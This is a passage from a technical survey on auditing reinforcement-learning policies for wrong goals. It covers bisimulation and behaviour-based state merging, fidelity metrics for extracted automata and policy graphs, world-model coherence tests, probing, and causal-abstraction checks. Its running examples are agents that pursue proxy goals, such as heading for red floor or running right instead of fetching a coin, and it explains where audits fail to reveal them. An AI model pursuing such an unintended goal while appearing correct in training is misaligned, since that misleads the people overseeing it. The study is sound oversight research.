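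*Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2020) illustrates bisimulation with a grid of 30 rows and 3 columns. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for any action in the right-hand column and 0 elsewhere. The row makes no difference to the reward, so the 90 cells reduce to three states, one per column. The left and middle columns both give no reward, but they stay separate because one move right reaches the right-hand column from the middle column but not from the left. An optimal plan for the three-state model is also optimal in the full grid.

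Suppose an agent in this grid has learned to go to the top row. In the three-state model, moving up leads from each state back to itself, so the agent appears to be wasting its moves. The model has no state for the top row. In the extreme case, every action earns the same reward everywhere, so all states are bisimilar and the environment reduces to a single state, however complicated it is.

### Distances between states

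Exact equality is a brittle requirement. Suppose two states differ only in their chance of reaching a third state, which pays a small reward. Bisimulation keeps the two apart however small the reward and the difference in chance. Transition probabilities usually come from estimates, so even states that really match will look slightly different. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

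d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T K_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) ].

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, and c_R and c_T are positive constants that add up to at most 1. K_d is the Kantorovich distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution over next states into the other. It is the smallest possible total when each amount of probability moved from a state u to a state v is multiplied by d(u, v). Because d appears on both sides of the formula, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they converge. Two states are at distance zero exactly when they are bisimilar.

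The distance limits how much two states can differ in V\*, the highest expected return that any policy can get from a state. Provided c_T is at least γ,

c_R |V\*(s) − V\*(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

Ferns and colleagues suggest c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, two states at a distance of 0.02 can differ in value by at most 2, on a scale that runs to 100.

The guarantee gets much weaker once states merge. If a program clusters all states within distance ε of a chosen state, the cluster's value can differ from a member's by up to 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.99 that is 20,000ε, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below 0.005. Ferns and colleagues also derive tighter bounds from the average distances within clusters. But all of these bounds concern the best achievable return, so they don't limit how differently a trained policy acts in two states that are close together.

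### Weaker criteria

Bisimulation compares states under every action, including actions that no sensible agent would take. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, calls this pessimism, and defines an on-policy bisimulation that considers only what a given policy π does. It averages rewards and transitions over the policy's own choices:

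R^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a), and

P^π(C | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(C | s, a).

Two states may share a class if, under the policy π, they have the same expected immediate reward R^π and the same probability P^π of moving into each class. The corresponding distance between two states bounds the difference in their expected returns V^π under that policy.

On-policy bisimulation also no longer matches actions by name. In one of Castro's examples, two states have the same optimal value, but the best action is a in one and b in the other. The ordinary bisimulation distance between them equals that value, but the on-policy distance is zero for a policy that takes the best action in each. An on-policy class can therefore contain states in which the policy takes different actions, as long as those actions yield the same rewards now and later.

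Castro also trained a neural network to approximate on-policy distances for an agent playing Space Invaders. The frames furthest from the opening frame were typically ones in which the agent was about to be killed. The distance is defined partly by the game's rewards, so this result mainly shows how the agent's situation affects its score rather than what matters to the agent.

Other criteria relax bisimulation differently. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman summarize a hierarchy of five criteria from their earlier work. The table lists them from strictest to loosest.

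| Criterion | What merged states have in common |
|---|---|
| Model (bisimulation) | Rewards and transitions for every action |
| All action values | The value of every action under every policy |
| Optimal action values | The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards |
| Best action and value | The best action and what it is worth |
| Best action | The best action only |

Planning in the merged model gives an optimal policy for the original problem under the first four criteria. Under "best action" it can give a worse policy, because states with the same best action may have very different expected future rewards, and a planner needs those rewards to choose which states to move to.

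Walsh and colleagues describe a small grid world in which the state also includes a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, for a penalty that depends on the current colour. Merging states by optimal action values must keep the colour and both coordinates. Merging by best action and its value drops the colour, because changing it is never the best action, and merging by best action alone keeps just one coordinate. All five criteria depend only on the task and its reward, so they group states the same way whichever policy an auditor is examining.

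### Merging by what the policy does

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a trained policy instead. They build an Abstract Policy Graph, which is a type of policy graph. The nodes of a policy graph are abstract states, and the graph records the observed probabilities of the policy's actions and of the next state. Building an Abstract Policy Graph requires a deterministic policy, a set of recorded transitions and the value function V^π, which many training methods already estimate.

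The program first discards any transition in which the recorded action isn't the one the current policy would take. It groups the remaining states by action. Then, within each group, it calculates how strongly each yes-or-no feature of the state is associated with value:

I_f = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁).

Here p₀ is the share of the group's states without the feature and q₀ is their average value, while p₁ and q₁ are the same quantities for the states with the feature. The program finds the feature with the largest absolute importance and splits that group in two. It repeats this until no feature's absolute importance exceeds a threshold in any group. Finally, it counts the recorded transitions between groups to get the probabilities on the arrows.

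Suppose half the states in the "move left" group have a red floor, and their average value is 6, compared with 4 for the others. The importance of floor colour is then 2 × √0.25 = 1. If only one state in a hundred had a red floor, the same difference in value would give an importance of about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would split the group when red floors are common and leave it whole when they are rare.

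Topin and Veloso tested the method on an invented manufacturing task, in which the agent makes items that may require other items first. In one graph, an abstract state covered exactly the situations in which the agent had items 2 and 3. In those situations it made item 1, which requires both. The number of concrete states doubled with each item and reached about a billion, while the number of abstract states grew more slowly than the number of items. The graphs summarize these policies well, but the policies came from a standard planning algorithm that solves the task optimally, so the tests don't show what the graph of a policy with a wrong goal would look like.

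The arrows are also approximations, because each probability is an average over all the states in a group, and the next group in the graph depends only on the current one. In versions of the task that involved chance, the graph's predictions of the agent's actions were steadily less accurate the further ahead they were.

The program first groups states by action, but every later split depends on V^π and so on a reward. Topin and Veloso chose value because it is readily available. The method is meant to group states from which the policy's actions have approximately the same distribution at every future step. An auditor could test for this directly by running the policy from many states and comparing its actions, which takes more computation but requires no reward. "Merging by behaviour" below means merging states in this way.

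### Red floor and running right

An auditor who merges states using bisimulation, or any other criterion based on reward, has to supply a reward function. The auditor doesn't yet know the policy's own goal, so the only reward function available is the intended one.

The first agent is in a corridor with an exit at the left end, and the intended reward is 1 for reaching the exit. A patch of red floor lies at one end or the other. During training it was always at the exit, and the agent learned to head for red. Floor colour doesn't affect the reward or where each action takes the agent, so two states that differ only in where the red patch lies are bisimilar. Merging all such states leaves one abstract state for each position in the corridor.

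If the patch is at each end equally often in the auditor's tests, the resulting graph shows the agent going left half the time and right half the time from the middle of the corridor. Floor colour perfectly predicts which way the agent goes, but the merging has removed colour from the graph, so the agent looks undecided or badly trained. Merging by behaviour would keep the two situations apart, because the agent acts differently in them.

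The second agent is a simplified version of Langosco and colleagues' coin-collecting agent. The intended reward is for reaching the coin, but the agent runs right, where the coin was in training, even when the coin is elsewhere. In a flat corridor, merging by behaviour produces a single state, "run right", with an arrow back to itself. This describes the policy exactly but doesn't include the coin. Someone who knew only that the agent had reached the coin in every training level might well label the state "go to the coin".

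Bisimulation under the intended reward keeps states with the coin on the agent's left separate from states with the coin on its right, because running right brings the agent closer to the reward only when the coin is on the right. A graph of the policy's moves between these states shows the agent running away from a coin on its left.

| Criterion | Red patch left or right | Coin left or right |
|---|---|---|
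| Bisimulation, intended reward | Merge | Separate |
| Same best action, intended reward | Merge | Separate |
| On-policy bisimulation, intended reward | Separate | Separate |
| Same behaviour | Separate | Merge |

On-policy bisimulation separates both pairs because each agent earns the reward in one situation and misses it in the other. That makes it useful for finding failures, but it would not always reveal the attraction to red. If there were a second exit at the right end, equally far from the middle, the red-floor agent would earn the same reward either way, and the two middle states would merge.

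An Abstract Policy Graph of the run-right agent may or may not separate states by the coin's position, depending on which levels are used to calculate the value function. A value function learned only in levels with the coin at the right end may not depend on where the coin is, and then the graph won't either. If the auditor recalculates the values in levels with the coin in other places, the coin's position becomes an important feature and the program splits states by it.

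### What a disagreement reveals

The two agents suggest that an auditor could look for wrong goals by comparing groupings of states based on the intended reward with groupings based on behaviour. This is an inference from the definitions, not an established test. If two states are bisimilar under the intended reward but the policy behaves differently in them, the policy is using a feature that makes no difference to that reward. If two states require different actions under the intended reward but the policy behaves the same in both, it is ignoring a feature it needs. The auditor can then list the differences between the two states to find candidates for that feature, such as floor colour or the position of the coin.

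The comparison works best with a different reward-based criterion in each direction. Bisimulation suits the search for features that the policy shouldn't be using, because bisimilar states are equivalent for every possible plan. It is too strict for the search for features that the policy ignores, where the auditor should compare best actions instead. In the corridor, for example, bisimulation separates positions three and four steps from the exit, even though an agent with the right goal goes left from both. Similarly, an agent in Walsh and colleagues' grid world can ignore colour without making a mistake, even though colour changes the value of an action it never takes.

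Some disagreements will be false alarms, and ties are probably the most common cause. Suppose two equally long paths lead round a pillar, and the agent takes whichever has a red floor. Two states that differ only in which path is red are bisimilar, and the agent acts differently in them but earns the same reward. The auditor can identify such ties by checking whether both actions are optimal under the intended reward. They may still be worth recording, since a preference for red could show up first where following it doesn't reduce the reward.

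Approximate merging causes another kind of false alarm. States within a distance ε of each other can differ in ways that matter slightly, and a good agent may respond to the difference, for instance by taking a path one step shorter. The bounds from Ferns and colleagues put an upper limit on how much return could be at stake.

Exact merging has the opposite problem, because with estimated probabilities almost every state ends up in its own class. An auditor then has no pairs to compare and never flags a policy. A learned abstraction can also be finer than necessary. Biza and colleagues gave their method six abstract states for the three-column grid, and it split the three true classes across all six. The result is still a bisimulation, but an auditor who compared only states within the same abstract state would miss some relevant pairs.

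An agent with limited sight may have good reason to use a feature that doesn't affect the reward. If the agent can't see the exit, and red floor is usually beside the exit, heading for red is sensible. Grouping the true states of the environment would wrongly count this against the agent. The auditor should group histories of observations instead, because histories that differ in floor colour imply different chances that the exit is on the left.

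Lack of skill can also produce a disagreement. An agent whose vision network never learned to detect coins will behave the same wherever the coin is, whatever its goal. Even when lack of skill isn't the cause, a disagreement identifies a feature, not a goal. The agent in the corridor would produce the same disagreement whether it was seeking red floor or avoiding grey floor.

### Soft states and longer steps

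Exact bisimulation often merges very little, so recent work relaxes it. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) compares several forms of merging on three standard test problems. In Four Rooms the agent navigates between rooms, in Taxi it picks up and drops off a passenger, and in DoorKey it fetches a key to open a door. An MDP homomorphism is a form of merging that can match an action in one state with a different action in another, such as "left" in one room with "right" in its mirror image. The figures give the effective number of state–action pairs that remain, as a share of the original number.

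| Problem | State–action pairs | State bisimulation | MDP homomorphism | Soft abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

In a soft abstraction, a concrete state belongs to several abstract states with different probabilities. One parameter controls the balance between compression and distortion, where distortion is a bisimulation-style distance between the original state–action pairs and the ones that stand in for them. Rosas proves that the error in the estimated values is at most

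(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the planner still is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error comes from the simplification. His procedure starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error. The soft abstractions in the table were the first to give optimal performance. They lose exact values, because they allow errors that don't change the best policy.

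Both relaxations are worthwhile for a planner, but they can make a wrong goal harder to see. In the middle of a symmetrical corridor, matching mirrored actions would merge "coin on the left" with "coin on the right", and the abstract actions would become "towards the coin" and "away from it". The run-right agent would then seem to choose between them at random. With soft states, if the policy takes two different actions in the same abstract state, an auditor also has to work out whether the policy varies or the grouping is imprecise.

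Rosas found that soft abstractions can be readable. In a task of keeping a ring of computers running, the abstract states carried information about the number of failed machines and the longest run of neighbouring failures. But he built these abstractions from the task's rewards and dynamics, so they show which features matter for the task. A policy with some other goal might track different features.

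Another way to merge more states is to compare them over longer stretches of time. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) replaces single actions with skills, which are short policies such as "drive to the next junction". Two histories may merge if the same skills are available after both, and if each skill has the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each class. A driver choosing between turns at a junction needs to know which lane the car is in, but if a single skill covers the whole trip, the rough location is enough. The paper proves that combining skills into longer ones never requires a finer grouping and can permit a coarser one.

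They tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. As they tightened a limit on how much information the abstract state could carry, planning with short skills failed first. With skills 20 steps long, the abstract state carried about 56 bits, and a separate network could predict the robot's position from it accurately (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect). With 5-step skills, the state carried 121 bits, but the prediction was less accurate (R² = 0.90) because more of the information concerned joint angles and velocities.

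The guarantee of optimality covers only the choice among the available skills, and the abstract states omit what happens during a skill. Suppose a warehouse robot has a skill for going to the loading bay, and the skill always takes the red-floored aisle when two routes are equally long. The reward and the end point are the same whichever aisle is red, so the abstraction merges situations that differ only in which aisle is red and loses the detail that would reveal the attraction to red. An auditor who uses such a model should also examine the policy inside each skill.

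Huang and colleagues train on many goals at once but don't give the current goal to the network that produces the abstract states, so ideally it merges only histories that are equivalent for every training goal. A similar approach could help an auditor who lacks the agent's reward function. The auditor would merge states only if they are bisimilar under the intended reward and under each of several suspected ones, much as researchers attach hypothesised desires to policy graphs. If "reach red floor" were among the suspected rewards, the two positions of the red patch would stay separate and the graph would show the agent heading for red. However, each extra reward tends to leave more states unmerged, and the merging can still hide a goal that nobody listed.

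## How is a machine's faithfulness measured, and is a faithful machine enough?

Every merger of states discards some information, so anyone who reads a goal from an extracted machine needs to know how well the machine matches the policy. Researchers measure this fidelity in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same machine. A machine can also score well on most of these measures and still misrepresent the few decisions an auditor cares about.

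### Matching actions and matching scores

The simplest measure is action agreement. A researcher runs the policy π and checks at each of N steps whether the machine m would have chosen the same action:

agreement = (1/N) Σₜ 1[m(hₜ) = π(hₜ)],

where hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to step t, and 1[…] equals 1 if the actions match and 0 otherwise. All steps count equally, which is a weakness because most steps are routine. Suppose the delivery robot takes 20 steps to cross its corridor. A rule that just repeats the robot's previous action would agree with it on 19 steps out of 20, yet it would be wrong at every shelf and every hatch. The histories also come from the policy's own runs. A machine that makes an occasional mistake while in control can end up in situations that the policy never entered, and agreement provides no information about those.

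Milani and colleagues separate fidelity from performance, the ordinary score on the task. Many papers nevertheless use performance as evidence of fidelity, by letting the machine act as a surrogate for the policy and comparing their returns:

ΔR = E[return of the policy] − E[return of the surrogate].

The score losses of machines extracted for Atari games such as Breakout and Space Invaders are differences of this kind. A difference of zero shows only that the two agents score equally well, which they can do even if they fail in different ways. A surrogate that outscores the original is also unfaithful. For example, in levels where the coin has moved, a surrogate that went to the coin would outscore the run-right agent and hide that agent's fault.

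### How predictable a policy graph is

Another approach asks how much uncertainty remains once the abstract state is known. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, split the uncertainty at a state s of a policy graph into action entropy and world entropy:

H_a(s) = −Σₐ P(a | s) log₂ P(a | s), and

H_w(s) = −Σₐ P(a | s) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) log₂ P(s′ | s, a).

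Action entropy measures, in bits, how unsure a reader of the graph is about the next action. World entropy measures how unsure the reader is about the next state once the action is known. For the whole graph, each entropy is averaged over the states, weighted by how often each state occurs. Merging everything into one state reduces world entropy to zero but leaves the actions hard to predict. Using finer states usually makes the actions easier to predict but raises world entropy.

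The researchers tested graphs on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup. The table shows one agent in a kitchen where the two cooks work in separate areas and have to pass items over a counter. The original pair scored 107.99 on average. (The paper's formula for return difference subtracts the surrogate's score from the original's, but its printed values evidently run the other way, as they do here.)

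| What the state description includes | Action entropy | World entropy | Surrogate's score minus original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own item, pots, directions to objects | 1.70 | 0.48 | −107.99 |
| The same, plus the partner's item | 1.57 | 0.68 | −107.99 |
| The same, plus the partner's position | 1.65 | 0.79 | +0.61 |
| The same, plus both | 1.49 | 0.91 | +8.61 |

Adding the partner's item to the description gives lower entropy of both kinds than adding the partner's position. But the surrogate built with the item scores zero, while the one built with the position matches the original policy's score. The surrogate built from the richest description outscores the original, and Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that such a graph may have captured a different policy.

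High action entropy can also come from the agent itself. In the same kitchen, an agent that picked actions at random had an action entropy of about 2.58 bits under every description. This is log₂ 6, the entropy of a uniform choice among the game's six actions. No graph of this agent could have lower action entropy, so the high value isn't evidence of a flaw in the graph.

### The traffic light

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a toy example to show how entropy can favour the wrong graph. A traffic light is red 50% of the time, yellow 45% and green 5%, whatever the agent does. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red earns a penalty, and nothing else affects the reward. The agent follows an optimal policy. It always goes up on green and left on yellow, and on red it chooses at random between left, down and right.

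One graph merges red with yellow. In the merged state, the agent goes left with probability (0.5 × ⅓ + 0.45)/0.95 ≈ 0.65, and down or right with probability 0.175 each. That state's entropy is 0.89 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Green's entropy is zero because the agent always goes up there. The average weighted by state frequency is 0.95 × 0.89 ≈ 0.85. The paper reports 0.89 for this graph, which is the merged state's unweighted entropy.

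The other graph merges yellow with green. In the merged state the agent goes left 90% of the time and up 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.33. Red remains a separate state with an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the average is about 0.71. This graph has the better entropy score, but a surrogate that samples actions from this graph goes up on green only one time in ten. The table adds other measures calculated from the same figures.

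| | No merger | Red with yellow | Yellow with green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action entropy (nats) | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Action agreement | 67% | 51% | 58% |
| Goes up on green (share of reward kept) | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Goes left on yellow | 100% | 65% | 90% |

Action agreement is also higher for the wrong graph, but only because the surrogate samples its actions. If it always took the most probable action, agreement would be 67% for the first merger and 62% for the second. Averaging the entropies without weighting them by frequency would also favour the first merger (0.45 against 0.71), but very rare states would then count as much as common ones. Looking only at low-entropy states would not help, because it would leave out red, where a mistake is serious but entropy is high because the agent chooses randomly among the three harmless actions.

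Return difference identifies the bad merger, since the surrogate loses 90% of the reward. This works only because the metric uses the designer's reward, which may not be the agent's goal. If the agent's real aim were to go left on yellow, the second graph would be the better guide to that aim, because its surrogate goes left on yellow 90% of the time and the first graph's surrogate only 65%. Yet the first would still score better on return difference. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues propose intention metrics, which score a graph against goals that a person has suggested.

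### Replaying logs and rejecting nonsense

If the researcher has only a log, the usual test is whether the machine can reproduce sequences that it was not built from. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, turn the logs of language-model agents into sequences of activities such as "search" and "edit". For a sequence of T activities, replay fitness is

fitness = k/T,

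where k is the number of activities for which the machine has a matching transition as it follows the sequence from its starting state. The researchers average this over all sequences.

Cho and colleagues prove that their merging step never lowers fitness on the log used to build the machine, because a merged state keeps all the outgoing arrows of its members. This is reassuring for prediction, but high fitness doesn't guarantee fidelity. A machine with a single state and a loop for every activity has perfect fitness only because it allows the activities in any order, so it doesn't describe the patterns in the log.

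They therefore also measure precision, the share of invalid sequences that the machine rejects. They create these sequences by drawing activities at random and by shuffling real sequences. On the datasets they tested, their machines rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of the shuffled ones. However, most of these sequences are easy to reject. The machines have one state per activity plus a starting state, so they retain only the latest activity. In one of the paper's examples, an agent receives a user's message, searches, edits, searches again and executes. A machine built from this run also accepts the sequence message, search, execute, because each pair of neighbouring activities in it also occurs in the run. If the agent never executes before editing, the machine fails to capture that rule, but its fitness is no lower. The agent might also produce some of the shuffled sequences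 in other circumstances, and the machine would be wrong to reject those.

Cross-entropy takes probabilities into account:

CE = −(1/T) Σₜ log₂ P̂(aₜ | qₜ),

where qₜ is the machine's state before activity aₜ, and P̂ is the probability estimated from counts. Cho and colleagues add one to every count so that an activity they have never seen in some state doesn't get a probability of zero. Lower values are better, but the agent's own randomness sets a floor. The main weakness is again averaging. Suppose the policy does something drastic in one step out of a thousand, and the machine gives it a probability of 1%. That step costs log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, but the average rises by only about 0.007 bits per step.

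### What random tests guarantee

A common way to answer L*'s equivalence queries is to compare the network with the machine on random histories. Let D be the distribution from which the tester draws the histories, and suppose that the machine and the policy disagree on at least a share ε of them. The chance that n independent tests all miss the disagreement is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

This probability is no more than δ if n ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 300 tests without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the machine is wrong on less than 1% of D. Since L* produces one candidate machine after another, each needs more tests than the last to keep the overall risk below δ.

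Cho and colleagues prove a similar result for logs. If each of a machine's r transitions appears in at least a share p of runs, then (1/p) ln(r/δ) independent runs are enough to see every transition with probability 1 − δ. For a coding agent's machine with 51 transitions, p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is about 693 runs.

These guarantees hold only for the distribution D that produced the samples. If deployment makes every history at most ten times as likely as it was under D, an error rate of 1% can grow to as much as 10%. For histories that D never produces, there is no bound. For example, a machine that heads for the coin and an agent that runs right behave the same way in every level where the coin is at the right-hand end, so even a million random tests on such levels would not distinguish them.

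A search for disagreements can find rare ones that random testing misses, as it did for the network that accepted "25.net" as an email address. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used such a search on 24 networks trained on chess games. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest datasets proposed legal moves 99.75–99.98% of the time. An adversary then played against each network, always choosing the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game.

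Some networks trained on a large collection of human games seemed more robust. Against one trained only to predict the next move, the adversary succeeded in about 39% of games that began with moves from the training data. When games began with 30 random legal moves by each player, the adversary succeeded in 86%. The high legal-move rate therefore depended partly on the games resembling the training data.

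### Accurate next steps, incoherent states

A policy or a model can also be right about nearly every next step while its implied states make no sense. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which also underlies the observation table in L*, two histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when the same continuations are valid after both. So if two states differ only in which long continuations are valid, checking one step at a time won't reveal that a model has confused them.

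*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows. Players drop discs until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to play in a full column. A model that ignores the board and picks columns at random still suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They propose two tests that compare longer continuations. The model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The compression test samples two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test samples two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model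 also allows after only that history. Precision is the share of continuations the model allows after only one history that are truly valid after only that history.

The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some networks trained only on shortest routes, some on shortest routes under varying traffic, and some on random walks. In the last column, a random legal turn replaced the network's choice 10% of the time.

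| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without detours, at least 96% of the routes from each network were valid. The standard test of the next turn doesn't distinguish between the networks, but the new tests identify the one that handles detours. Even that network failed to recognize half of the cases where two routes led to the same place. When the researchers reconstructed its implied map, they found streets running in impossible directions. Occasional random errors would not explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

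The pattern also appears in seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set with three people, but its compression precision was only 0.21, so it usually allowed different continuations after two equivalent sets of clues.

In a follow-up, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, investigated what such models use to group inputs if not the true state. They repeatedly adapted each model to small artificial datasets in which every true state had a random label, 0 or 1. They then measured how often the model gave two new inputs the same label:

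R-IB = P(same prediction | same state), and

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A model that has learned the true states should score high on both measures. In the board game Othello, the models tended to group different boards together when they had the same legal next moves. A network trained on planetary orbits predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers adapted it to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

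These studies compare a network with a known set of rules. An auditor has no such rules for an extracted machine, but could use the machine in their place. The auditor would sample pairs of histories that the machine merges, run the policy on both with the same long continuation, and count how often its actions differ. The auditor would then repeat this with histories that the machine keeps apart. This would expose incorrect mergers that action agreement misses, and it requires no reward function. However, it requires running the policy on chosen inputs, and the result depends on the continuations chosen. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) uses a related method for chess, comparing the move sequences that are legal from the true position with those legal from the position a model outputs. The paper notes that this takes a lot of computation and that the results depend on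 the length of the sequences.

### Does the network work the way the machine does?

All these measures compare behaviour, but two systems can behave alike for different reasons. Milani and colleagues object that an agent may act as if it were following an extracted machine without working that way internally.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to read a series of up to 20 items and then produce the same number of responses. Recurrent networks and small transformers both exceeded 99% accuracy. The recurrent networks kept a running count that went up with each item and down with each response. The transformers kept no count and recomputed the answer from the whole sequence at every step. A machine extracted from behaviour would be much the same for both types, but its states would correspond to something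 inside only the recurrent networks.

A probe, a simple classifier that predicts the machine's state from the network's internal activity, can check for such a correspondence. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), a linear probe recovered the state of a task automaton with more than 99% accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, and 94% in a grid world. As with behavioural tests, the result depends on the data. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) applied probes to agents trained on tasks with a hidden automaton. On one task that required counting in fives, the recovery score fell from 0.48 on the agent's own play to 0.26 on random play.

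More importantly, probing shows that information is present but not that the network uses it, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out. For example, Balogh and Jelasity used a probe to read the board from each of their chess networks, and one of their adversaries tried to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible. When this adversary did force an illegal move from a network trained on a large dataset, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. In those cases, the network made an illegal move even though the correct information was available.

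Causal abstraction is a stricter standard. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) requires the network and the simpler model to develop in step under any intervention, and not just in normal operation. For a recurrent policy, let f be the network's memory update, δ the machine's transition function and τ a map from memory vectors to machine states. The condition is then

τ(f(h, o)) = δ(τ(h), o)

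for every observation o and every memory h, including memories that a researcher has altered. The action must match as well.

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and lets the second run continue. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, predicts that if the copied state is e and the next operation in the receiving run is r, the next state should be r(e). For the delivery robot, copying the "right" state into a run where the robot is heading left should make it turn round, continue to the hatch and then head left again. Swapping activity between two memories that the machine merges should change nothing.

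A recurrent network carries forward only its memory vector, so copying the whole vector from one run into another always makes the network act as the first run would have acted on the new observations. This would happen even if the machine's states corresponded to nothing inside the network. *Beyond the Training Horizon* similarly notes that replacing a whole state can transfer several properties at once. An informative test therefore replaces only the part of the memory that supposedly encodes the machine's state.

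Grant and colleagues do this with a method called distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation Q that gathers one variable into a few coordinates. A matrix D selects those coordinates, and the altered memory is

h′ = Q⁻¹[(1 − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source].

If the source run has three responses left to produce and the target run has seven, the network should produce three more after the swap and then stop. In the recurrent networks, the match with a simple counting program was very close, approximate or absent, depending on the architecture and details of the task. The counts also behaved partly like continuous quantities, so a machine with separate states would only approximate them.

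The standard also sets no limit on how complicated the map τ may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that causal abstraction becomes uninformative without such a limit, because a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network. A researcher should therefore fix the type of map in advance and check that it fails on an untrained network.

No published study appears to have applied this full test to a finite machine extracted from a reinforcement-learning policy, though two come close. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) altered the memories of recurrent policies. Without a copied memory, the policies typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but with a memory copied from a successful run they took about 50. Randomizing all but a few selected dimensions of the copied memory left the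 figure at 50, whereas randomizing the selected dimensions returned it to 250. This is good evidence that those dimensions hold the information the policy has gained during the run, but the experiment doesn't test whether they change from step to step as a machine predicts.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do require a simplified model to respond to interventions as the full system does. In tasks that include robot table tennis, they make small random changes to a policy's actions and learn a single summary variable that explains how those changes affect total reward. Their interventions show how actions affect reward, but not how the policy's memory produces the actions, and the reward is again one that the designer chose.

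Koul and colleagues' machines are the natural candidates for a full test because they come from the network's own memory. A researcher could take the original network, without the discrete codes added later, and learn a linear map from its memory to the states of the minimized machine. The researcher would then swap only the mapped part of the memory between runs and count how often the next 20 actions match the machine's prediction. Repeating this with shuffled state labels would show how much of the match comes from the map's flexibility.

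## What have machines extracted from game and control policies shown?

In 2018, Koul and colleagues inserted quantized bottlenecks into policies for six Atari games. Each policy received one small greyscale image at a time and had a memory vector of 32 numbers. The games were deterministic, so the same actions from the start always produced the same game. The table gives the range over four combinations of code sizes.

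| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimizing | States after | Observation codes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

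The Pong machine works like the one for the Amnesia task. It maps each image to an action and needs no memory. The Freeway and Bowling machines work like the one for the Blind task. They ignore the screen and follow a fixed sequence of actions, so their policies are called open-loop. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the policy presses "up" at every step. In Bowling, it performs an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is not obvious from watching it play. The other three machines use both memory and observations.

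The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders come from the rounding, since minimization left the scores unchanged. Koul and colleagues traced them to rare moments that the codes represented poorly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network does this, but the version with codes waits until time runs out. Because of this extraction error, someone who had only the machine might conclude that the original policy stops pursuing points once the board is clear.

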